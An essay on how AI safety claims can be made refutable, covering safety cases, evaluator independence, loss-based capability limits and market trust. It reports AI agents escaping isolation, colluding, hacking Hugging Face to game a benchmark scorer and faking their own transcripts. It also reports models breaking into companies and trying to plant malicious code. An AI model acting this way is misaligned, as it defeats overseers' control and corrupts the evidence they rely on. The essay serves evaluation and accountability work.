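In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. Nobody has to trust those agents, because a program called Lean checks every step. Proofs about software can be checked the same way, so if AI can write such proofs this quickly, a project on the scale of seL4 may no longer need 20 person-years.

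This makes the verifier's part of guaranteed safe AI much easier, above all for the ordinary software around a model. Payment gates, permission systems and isolated test environments are all programs with fairly clear jobs. When Claude models broke into real companies during Anthropic's security exercises, a misconfigured connection had given them access. "No route leads from this machine to the internet" is a short and exact specification. An attempt to prove that the actual configuration met it would have failed and exposed the mistake. For some tasks, an AI can also write an ordinary program together with a proof that it is correct, and the customer can run that program instead of the AI.

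Proofs about the neural network itself remain much harder. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s why Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the agents had an argument to work from. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a large language model would never help a poisoner. If even one prompt gets it to help, the claim is false and no amount of computing will prove it.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Lean checked the proofs of Anthropic's lattice results against formal statements, but that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. Computational Complexity notes that the Lean proof about the exponential time hypothesis establishes a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis,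 and any specialist can see the difference by comparing the two statements.

A safety specification is harder to check in this way, because often the only thing to compare it with is what the customers want, which they may never have written down. An AI could prove within an hour that the invoice agent pays only accounts on the approved list, but somebody who knows the business would still have to ask how a forger might get onto that list.

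## How to state a safety claim so that it can fail

A proof and a test both need an exact statement to check, and many announcements about AI don't contain one. "Our invoice agent is safe" doesn't specify a harm or a failure rate, so the company can keep repeating it whatever the agent does with a customer's money. A company can also start with an exact claim and loosen it each time something goes wrong.

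### How a refutable claim becomes irrefutable

Suppose the company promises that its agent will pay no forged bill this year, and in March the agent pays one. The company could admit that the claim was false. But it could also reply that:

- "no forged bill" meant "hardly any";
- the agent is still learning and will get there eventually;
- the bill wasn't forged, because a real supplier wrote it and a thief only changed the bank details;
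- the customer misused the agent by forwarding a suspicious email to it;
- the customer's software had cut off part of the sender's address.

"Hardly any" removes the threshold, so no number of payments could refute the claim. Guidance for developers can also leave out the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a procedure in which developers decide whether the risk that remains after their safeguards is acceptable, based on how people will use the model and on "the broader risk landscape". This is reasonable for general guidance because a medical assistant and a video game need different limits. But a developer that never sets a limit for its own model has not made a claim that a year of bad results could refute.

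Excluding misuse can make a safety claim impossible to refute. Everybody who sends the agent a forged bill is misusing it. If misuse doesn't count, the promise that the agent pays no forged bill becomes "the agent pays no forged bill unless somebody tries to deceive it", and the agent could pay every forged bill it receives without breaking that promise.

People defend other predictions about AI in similar ways. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes people who said AI would never match humans at some task, then looked for reasons to ignore the result when it did. Others predicted that superhuman general AI would exist by now and insist that today's models prove them right. Someone who predicts that a model will "soon" cause a disaster can postpone the date every year.

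### When a failed test has more than one explanation

Some of these replies may be true. The customer's software may really have cut off the address, and the agent might have caught the forgery if it had seen the whole email. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in 1906 why a failed experiment can't settle such questions by itself, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. A hypothesis H predicts an observation O only with the help of other assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ:

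(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies O.

If O doesn't happen, that shows only that at least one item in the brackets is false. For the invoice agent, H might be "the agent recognises forgeries". The assumptions would include that the agent received the whole email, that its payment filter was running, and that the bill was forged.

Scientists are sometimes right to save a hypothesis by giving up an assumption. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it must be. In 1846 Johann Galle searched that part of the sky and found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit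 with a new theory of gravity.

Both of Le Verrier's rescues were legitimate, although only one succeeded, because each gave astronomers a place to look. The company's excuse about the cut-off address is also legitimate, because somebody can restore the address, give the agent the bill again 100 times, and see whether it still pays. But if the software was cutting off addresses all year, the company must also accept that the months without a bad payment are no evidence of how the agent behaves when it sees the whole email.

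A real case is harder to sort out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

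Most of these agents ran on an internal research model, but about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Someone who had claimed that Sol is safe for the public could reply that OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate. OpenAI could find out by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy with the filters on. A good result would save only the claim that Sol is safe with its filters on.

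Impossible tasks help explain why the trouble started, but they are a poor excuse for it. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Customers will sometimes give agents impossible tasks too, and the instructions had made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw.

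### Writing the claim out

Most of these arguments are avoidable if the claimant settles the details beforehand. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly somebody is claiming, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. "Model M is safe" already fails to answer what is being claimed. Here is one way to rewrite it for the invoice agent, with the excuse that each part removes:

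| Part | Wording | Excuse it removes |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Model M, version 4.2, with its payment filter on | "That was a different version" |
| Use | Paying bills of up to $10,000 from the ordinary inboxes of small businesses | "Nobody should use it for that" |
| Harm | Money goes to an account that the supplier doesn't control, even if somebody deceived the agent | "That was misuse" |
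| Rate | Fewer than one such payment per million sessions, where a session is one pass through an inbox | "It hardly ever happens" |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 | "It will get there eventually" |
| Judge | An accounting firm that the customers choose and that can see every payment | "We looked into it and found no fault" |
| Withdrawal condition | At 16 such payments in the first ten million sessions, the company withdraws the claim and switches off automatic payment | "We are monitoring the situation" |

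The version matters because developers keep changing their products. Mossel (2026) points out in *The Refutability Gap* that once a developer has updated a language model, even the original researchers may be unable to repeat their experiment on it. Mossel is criticising claims that models can reason and make discoveries, which are also often impossible to refute. For example, when a company announces that its model has made a discovery, outsiders can't search the training data to check whether it was already there.

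Before release, the company would need about three million test sessions without a bad payment to support the stated rate with 95% confidence. Once customers are using the agent, the judge can count failures instead. An agent that fails exactly once per million sessions will make ten bad payments in ten million sessions on average, but the number will vary by luck:

| Bad payments in ten million sessions | What the judge can conclude |
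|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The evidence supports the claim. An agent at the limit would do this well only about 3% of the time. |
| 5 to 15 | The evidence doesn't settle the matter. |
| 16 or more | The evidence contradicts the claim. An agent at the limit would do this badly only about 5% of the time. |

If an agent fails twice as often as promised, this rule would catch it about 84% of the time. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but a single successful email sent to every customer could push the failure count past 16 in a morning.

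An exact rate can still mislead. Suppose an agent makes ten bad payments in ten million sessions, a rate of one in a million. If only one session in 1,000 contains a forged bill, the agent received 10,000 forgeries and paid one in every 1,000. The company could lower its rate per session by signing up customers who never receive forgeries. A customer who often receives them should ask for the rate per forged bill.

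A company has little reason to publish a claim this exact if its competitors call their agents safe without saying more, because it alone risks embarrassment if its claim fails. Large buyers could change that. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* proposes that US federal agencies require the systems they buy to come with evidence stating which constraints were checked, by what method, and how uncertain the result is.

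### Safety cases

A claim with all seven parts still needs an argument that it is true. In other dangerous industries, companies often present this argument as a safety case. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For the invoice agent, the main claim might rest on three others: the agent recognises nearly all forgeries, as test sessions indicate; the filter blocks payments to accounts that aren't on the approved list, which the company has proved; and staff can stop a suspicious payment within an hour, as they have shown in drills. The author also has to explain why these three claims together are enough to support the main claim, and list the assumptions, for example that no forger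 can edit the approved list.

The 2024 guide *Safety Cases* distinguishes four kinds of argument about advanced AI. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that controls would stop it if it tried. If the system is capable and the controls might fail, the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy, meaning that it won't try to cause one. Finally, the developer might defer to other AI systems that judge it safe, once there is good reason to trust them. Each kind of argument has a typical way of failing. A model may hide an ability during tests, or learn to get around a control. Evidence of trustworthiness is weak if the model can recognise a test, and an AI adviser may be wrong for the same reasons as the system it is judging.

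Breaking a safety claim into premises shows critics where to attack. It can also make the whole argument look stronger than it is, because a reader who checks the premises one at a time may find every one convincing. If the main claim depends on ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

#### What AI developers have done

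AI developers have begun to write documents of this kind. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework called for a review of a safety case before releasing any model that reaches certain dangerous levels of capability. The same year Anthropic published its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which argued that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not negligible.

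Anthropic deserves credit for raising its risk rating from "very low" to "low" after the break-ins of 2026, because it let bad news count against its own argument. But neither label is a rate, so an outsider can't work out how many more incidents it would take to reach "moderate", or whether "very low" had been wrong all along.

#### Evidence from one side

Safety engineers were criticising safety cases long before AI developers began writing them. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed about a year earlier, had missed the danger. In the official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork to support a conclusion they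 already held.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that the safety case format encourages this. She would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

AI companies have another reason to be optimistic about a system's safety, because they are selling it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) note that the companies that make and sell AI also help design the evaluations, which are then used as marketing and as evidence about whether regulation is needed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose.

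Regulators and developers can address this without abandoning safety cases. A regulator could have a second team write the case against the system, give that team the same access as the first and a reward for finding flaws, and publish both cases together. The developer could also record every serious doubt anyone raised and what evidence would settle it. If the invoice company's file contains no such doubts, either nobody looked for any or somebody removed them.

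### Cotra's diagnosis

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors, is about how developers could make "verifiable claims" about their AI systems. The paper uses the phrase more loosely than a logician would, for claims that are precise enough to be falsifiable and that evidence can support or undermine. Its proposals include outside audits, rewards for people who discover flaws, and shared records of incidents.

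Six years later, in September 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and took part in its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra (2026) writes that what AI companies claim about the risk of losing control of AI is still "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. No company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them.

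Cotra therefore thinks that calls to verify companies' claims or audit their safety cases are premature. She wants companies to produce and publish far more concrete evidence, and outside investigators to work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for inventive ways to test them. They should then publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence means.

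She gives several reasons for publishing the evidence rather than sharing it privately. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange detailed information, so they learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents. Publication also brings in scientists who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do. And it lets everybody judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

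But a company could publish thousands of pages of evidence about its models and never say which result would make it stop. It has no reason to wait to name that result for the invoice agent, because people know what a forged bill is and can count the payments. Cotra's argument is much stronger for loss of control. People haven't agreed on what counts as a partial loss of control, so any rate a company wrote into the claim would be a guess that looked like a measurement.

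A company can make narrow safety claims that an auditor could refute today. It might promise that its monitors review, within an hour, every action its agents take on company systems, or that it will report within a week any agent's escape from an isolated test. Keeping either promise would not establish that its AI is under control, but breaking one would be a clear, early warning.

### What METR saw at OpenAI

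Cotra presents the investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an attempt at this kind of openness. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days in July and August 2026. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They also studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

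OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attackers worked, but not whether other agents on the message board behaved differently. After METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI added a larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An investigator who had received only the first set, with no right to ask for more, could not have made that check.

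The published report describes how the agents organised the attack, how they reasoned about joining it, and how some of them learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions METR points out. METR did not publish its code or the prompts it gave to the AI systems that helped with the analysis.

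OpenAI also decided which questions were in scope. METR did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. Its report therefore can't support a claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators overlooked for some time, and METR can't rule out that the agents lied. Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had deliberately faked, though the faking METR found was all small in scale and easy to spot. METR also discloses that its staff knew while editing that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their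 decisions about the text, though they stand by its conclusions.

The report is strong evidence of what happened, such as that hundreds of agents co-operated in attacking an outside company. It does not show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the transcripts came from one hacking benchmark in which many tasks were impossible, and only from agents that had found the message board.

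### Why access is not evidence

Several companies have since promised outsiders more access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Brookings asks in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) how to ensure that such arrangements produce useful results. An evaluator may spend a month inside a company and leave the public no better informed if the company picks the questions or keeps the answers confidential.

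METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

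Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's AI research had doubled, though the true figure could be anything from a 30% increase to a tripling. Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, or publish Anthropic's own estimate of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Anthropic may be sincere, and even right, in worrying about helping competitors speed up, since that could increase the danger. But readers can't check whether the evidence supports a doubling, so they have to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

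Most evaluators get less than METR did. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often have little time, limited information and limited access to the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a company could claim to comply whether it gives an evaluator three days or three months.

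The timing of tests also matters. Evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to work as an evaluator inside companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates support it.

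Outsiders can also test a system without the company's permission. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, did this in the covert tests of chatbots it reported in 2026. A company can't prepare for a tester it doesn't know about, but a covert tester sees only what any customer would see.

### When a number replaces the goal

According to Goodhart's law, people judged by a metric start to pursue the metric instead of the goal behind it. A company that tries to make its claims refutable by choosing something easy to measure runs this risk. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the problem is especially hard to avoid with AI, partly because models can detect what an evaluation is for.

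In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measurable quantity as a basis for limits on AI. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a text consists of N tokens (words or pieces of words), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at step i, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

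Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The idea is attractive because loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and improvements in loss have accompanied advances in mathematics and cybersecurity, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

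Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which provides much of a model's capability. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the intervening time finding better ways to train models.

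OpenAI's models show that capability can rise considerably with little change in loss. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. A limit on loss set slightly beyond GPT-4's level might therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

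Scores from different labs are also hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one model splits the sentence into 20 tokens and the other into 15, their perplexities are about 32 and 100. Labs could avoid this problem by measuring per character, but they would also have to test on the same text, and none of them could have trained on it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies' curves can be compared only in shape, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

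Loss can still be useful despite these objections. Thezvi, who raises two of them, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several, and Pachocki proposed combining it with others. But "our model is within the limit" is a claim about how well a model predicts text, not about whether it is safe. It could be true of a model that pays every forged bill it receives.

The limit supports a claim of safety only on the further assumption that people can adequately monitor any model within it. Labs could state that assumption as a separate prediction, for example that monitors will catch at least 95% of deliberately planted sabotage by any model within the limit, both before and after reinforcement learning. If monitors caught less than 95% of the sabotage by a permitted model, the limit would be too loose, and the labs would have to tighten it.

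Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that they don't say where the limit should be, who would check that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. No lab can break the limit until somebody specifies those details.

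## What people can reasonably trust when safety cannot be checked

Few users of an AI system will read its system card or an outside evaluator's report, and most couldn't judge the evidence if they did. A small business that buys the invoice agent has to trust someone else's claim that it is safe. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on who makes the claim and what the business wants the agent to do.

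### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trusting something doesn't make it trustworthy. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that more trust is a foolish aim, since the investors who lost their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. She would rather people trusted only the trustworthy, which means judging whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. A parent might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, it is hard to say whether you trust AI until you know what the AI is supposed to do.

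Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An accountant may trust the invoice agent but not use it because there is no time to set it up, or distrust it but use it because the boss insists. Trust is calibrated if it matches what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system too much and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automatic controllers too little and lost the benefits of using them.

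Nobody knows exactly what rare harms a system can cause, so users can at best match their trust to the evidence. The invoice agent's 10,000 clean tests justify trusting it with a few hundred similar inboxes, but not with a million.

Some philosophers set a higher standard for trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes the view that trust involves the other party's goodwill, and raises the question of whether someone can trust a person they monitor closely. On that view, customers only rely on the agent, as they rely on a clock, so they can check its payments without insulting anyone. They can trust or distrust only the people who built and tested it.

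### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists call something a credence good if buyers may be unable to judge its quality even after using it. Clothes and wine are different, because buyers can inspect clothes before paying and judge a wine by drinking it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two definitions. In one, customers can tell whether a repair worked but not whether they needed such an expensive one. In the other, they know what they want but can't observe whether they got it, as with tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins.

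Customers can learn little from their own experience about how safe an AI system is against rare harm. Suppose one invoice agent pays a forged bill once in a million sessions and another does so once in 10,000, and each customer runs 500 sessions a year. After a year, 99.95% of the first agent's customers and 95% of the second's will have seen no such payment. Almost everyone in both groups could honestly recommend their agent. Customers do notice frequent faults, such as misread amounts, so they may conclude that an agent is safe because it does its routine work well.

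### How careless makers could drive out careful ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. A "lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Suppose half of all AI systems are safe and worth 100 to a buyer, and half are unsafe and worth 40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, 70. A safe system costs 80 to make, so careful makers lose 10 on every sale and leave the market. Once buyers realise only unsafe systems are left, the price falls to 40. Careless makers still earn a profit if an unsafe system costs 20 to make. Every safe system that goes unsold is a loss of 20, the difference between the 100 it is worth to a buyer and the 80 it costs to make.

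Suppose buyers value a safe system at 100 and an unsafe one at 40, but cannot tell them apart. If a share s of the systems is safe, buyers will pay 40 + 60s for any system. If a safe system costs 80 to make, careful makers can cover their costs only when s is at least two thirds. They can stay in the market if 70% of systems are safe, because the price is 82. If only 60% are safe, the price is 76, so careful makers leave and eventually only unsafe systems remain.

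With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p of up to 2, only owners of cars worth less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to buyers, so they refuse to pay p. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to buyers. No car is sold, although each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

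The spiral depends on four assumptions: makers know which systems are safe and buyers don't, every system sells at the same price, buyers know the average quality, and careless makers don't pay for the harm they cause. The first assumption is doubtful for AI, because developers can't verify that their own models are safe either. But they know how carefully they tested a model and which results they left out. The example still works if "safe" means "carefully made" and careful work makes a system worth more on average.

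Buyers may also overestimate how many systems are safe. If they believe that 90% are safe when only half are, they will pay 94 for systems worth 70 on average. Careful makers stay and sales look healthy, but a careless maker earns 74 on each sale and a careful one only 14, so careful makers have a strong reason to become careless. Excessive trust can therefore ruin this market too, and the damage takes longer to notice.

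#### What could stop the spiral

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies. Dulleck and colleagues tested related ones in an experiment with 936 people who traded as buyers and sellers. Liability, which obliged sellers to provide something good enough to solve the buyer's problem, was crucial to how well the market worked. Letting buyers see what they had received had at best a minor effect, and letting them recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often supplied quality that was too low.

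These results may not fully apply to AI. The experimenters enforced liability by removing the option to cheat, whereas a customer may have to prove in court that an AI system caused a loss. The buyers in the experiments could also see afterwards whether their problem was solved. Reputation would probably work even less well against rare harms, because nearly all of a careless maker's customers would be unharmed and satisfied.

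A guarantee can provide information that a test doesn't. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it accepts returns without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. Suppose a customer loses $5,000 whenever an AI agent pays a forged bill, and the company promises to refund the loss. If each customer runs 500 sessions a year, the promise costs the company $2.50 per customer per year if the agent fails once in a million sessions, and $250 if it fails once in 10,000. A careless company that knows its failure rate would find the same offer expensive. But such a promise is worth little if the losses could exceed everything the company owns, and nothing after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

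In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how disclosing information about AI systems affects people's use of them. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

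Other participants saw an accuracy score for each system, though a third of the lemons also scored well. The scores helped them avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but did not make them use AI more. The scores became less useful as the number of lemons rose. When six of the ten systems were lemons, four of the six high scorers were good, but when nine were lemons, only one of the four high scorers was good.

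Another 30 participants had full information about quality, yet they delegated only about 58% of their decisions and earned around 20% less than they could have. So information helped people choose a system more than it made them willing to use one. All the participants learned immediately whether each answer was right. Buyers worried about rare harms don't get that feedback, so they would probably do worse.

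### Whom to believe

People who can't judge a system can try to judge whoever vouches for it. The developer knows the most but also gains the most from a sale. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that models inside the labs haven't necessarily been through much safety testing, and that the evaluations labs publish may not represent how they have used a model. A developer is more believable when it reports something against its own interest, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins.

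*Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes the view that buyers of credence goods generally trust an independent third party more than the producer. That trust makes sense only if the third party really is independent. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) that separating doctors from pharmacies removes the doctor's profit from prescribing unnecessary drugs. An evaluator who needs the developer's next contract has a conflict of interest similar to that of a doctor who sells drugs.

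A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, shows how much this can matter. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

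METR took no payment for investigating OpenAI's agents, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but it needs their consent to test a model before release. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a press report that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access, the first time it had done so with a frontier model. Anthropic has not explained why.

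Independent evaluators are valuable partly because they may disagree with the developer. In a July 2026 test by the institute, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anthropic and the institute each later replayed the incident. According to Brinsa, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays and its newer models in 0–13%, and doubted that awareness of being tested explained the improvement. The institute was unsure whether the newer models were better aligned or had only recognised the test. Readers who can't settle the question can accept that the newer models attacked less often in these replays without assuming the same would hold elsewhere.

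#### How much an approval is worth

An evaluator's approval is informative only if unsafe systems often fail to get it. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and an evaluator approves 95% of the safe ones and 50% of the unsafe ones. An approved system then has a 66% chance of being safe. In the lemons example, buyers would pay about 79 for it, still less than a careful maker's cost of 80. If the evaluator approves only 10% of unsafe systems, the chance rises to 90% and the price to about 94.

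Researchers can estimate these approval rates by planting flaws in some systems, though natural flaws may be harder to find. People can reasonably defer to an evaluator that does well on such checks, gets paid whatever it concludes, can publish unfavorable results, and has tested the version customers will use, with the same permissions. The same conditions apply to a regulator, which may also have the legal power to demand access.

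Customers also need evidence they can understand. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that audits and similar checks should give institutions a reason to behave well and help outsiders decide whom to trust, but that many fail at the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which patients sign without understanding it. The evidence that Cotra wants companies to publish would help specialists, but most customers would find it no easier to use than a consent form. A refund promise or a short list of past failures would be more useful to them.

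### What surveys record

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of US adults, all based on random samples. The first two rows below come from two of those surveys, by the Pew Research Center and Gallup. The next two come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the last from Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*.

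| What the survey asked | Positive | In between | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you more excited or more concerned about the increased use of AI in daily life? (June 2026, 3,488 adults) | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Does AI do more good or more harm? (May 2026, 3,270 adults) | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? (September 2026) | 34% | Not offered | 53% |
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? (September 2026) | 24% | Not offered | 74% |
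| How much do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? (May 2025, 3,007 adults) | 31% | Not offered | 69% |

Far more people give a positive answer when a question has no middle option. But negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, and the balance has worsened. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of people who were more concerned than excited to those who were more excited than concerned rose from about two to one in 2021 to over five to one in 2026, although Pew changed the wording slightly in between. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but Gallup (2026) reports that it has fallen since. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), based on the same survey, finds that 79% of people aged 18 to 29 don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

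According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults found that 67% distrust the government to regulate AI and 59% distrust companies to manage it responsibly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either political party to manage AI. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Many people evidently want somebody to check AI but don't trust the government to do it.

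In the survey of 5,119 adults, 49% used chatbots and 59% distrusted the companies that make them. At least 8% of adults must therefore do both, so some people rely on AI without trusting its makers.

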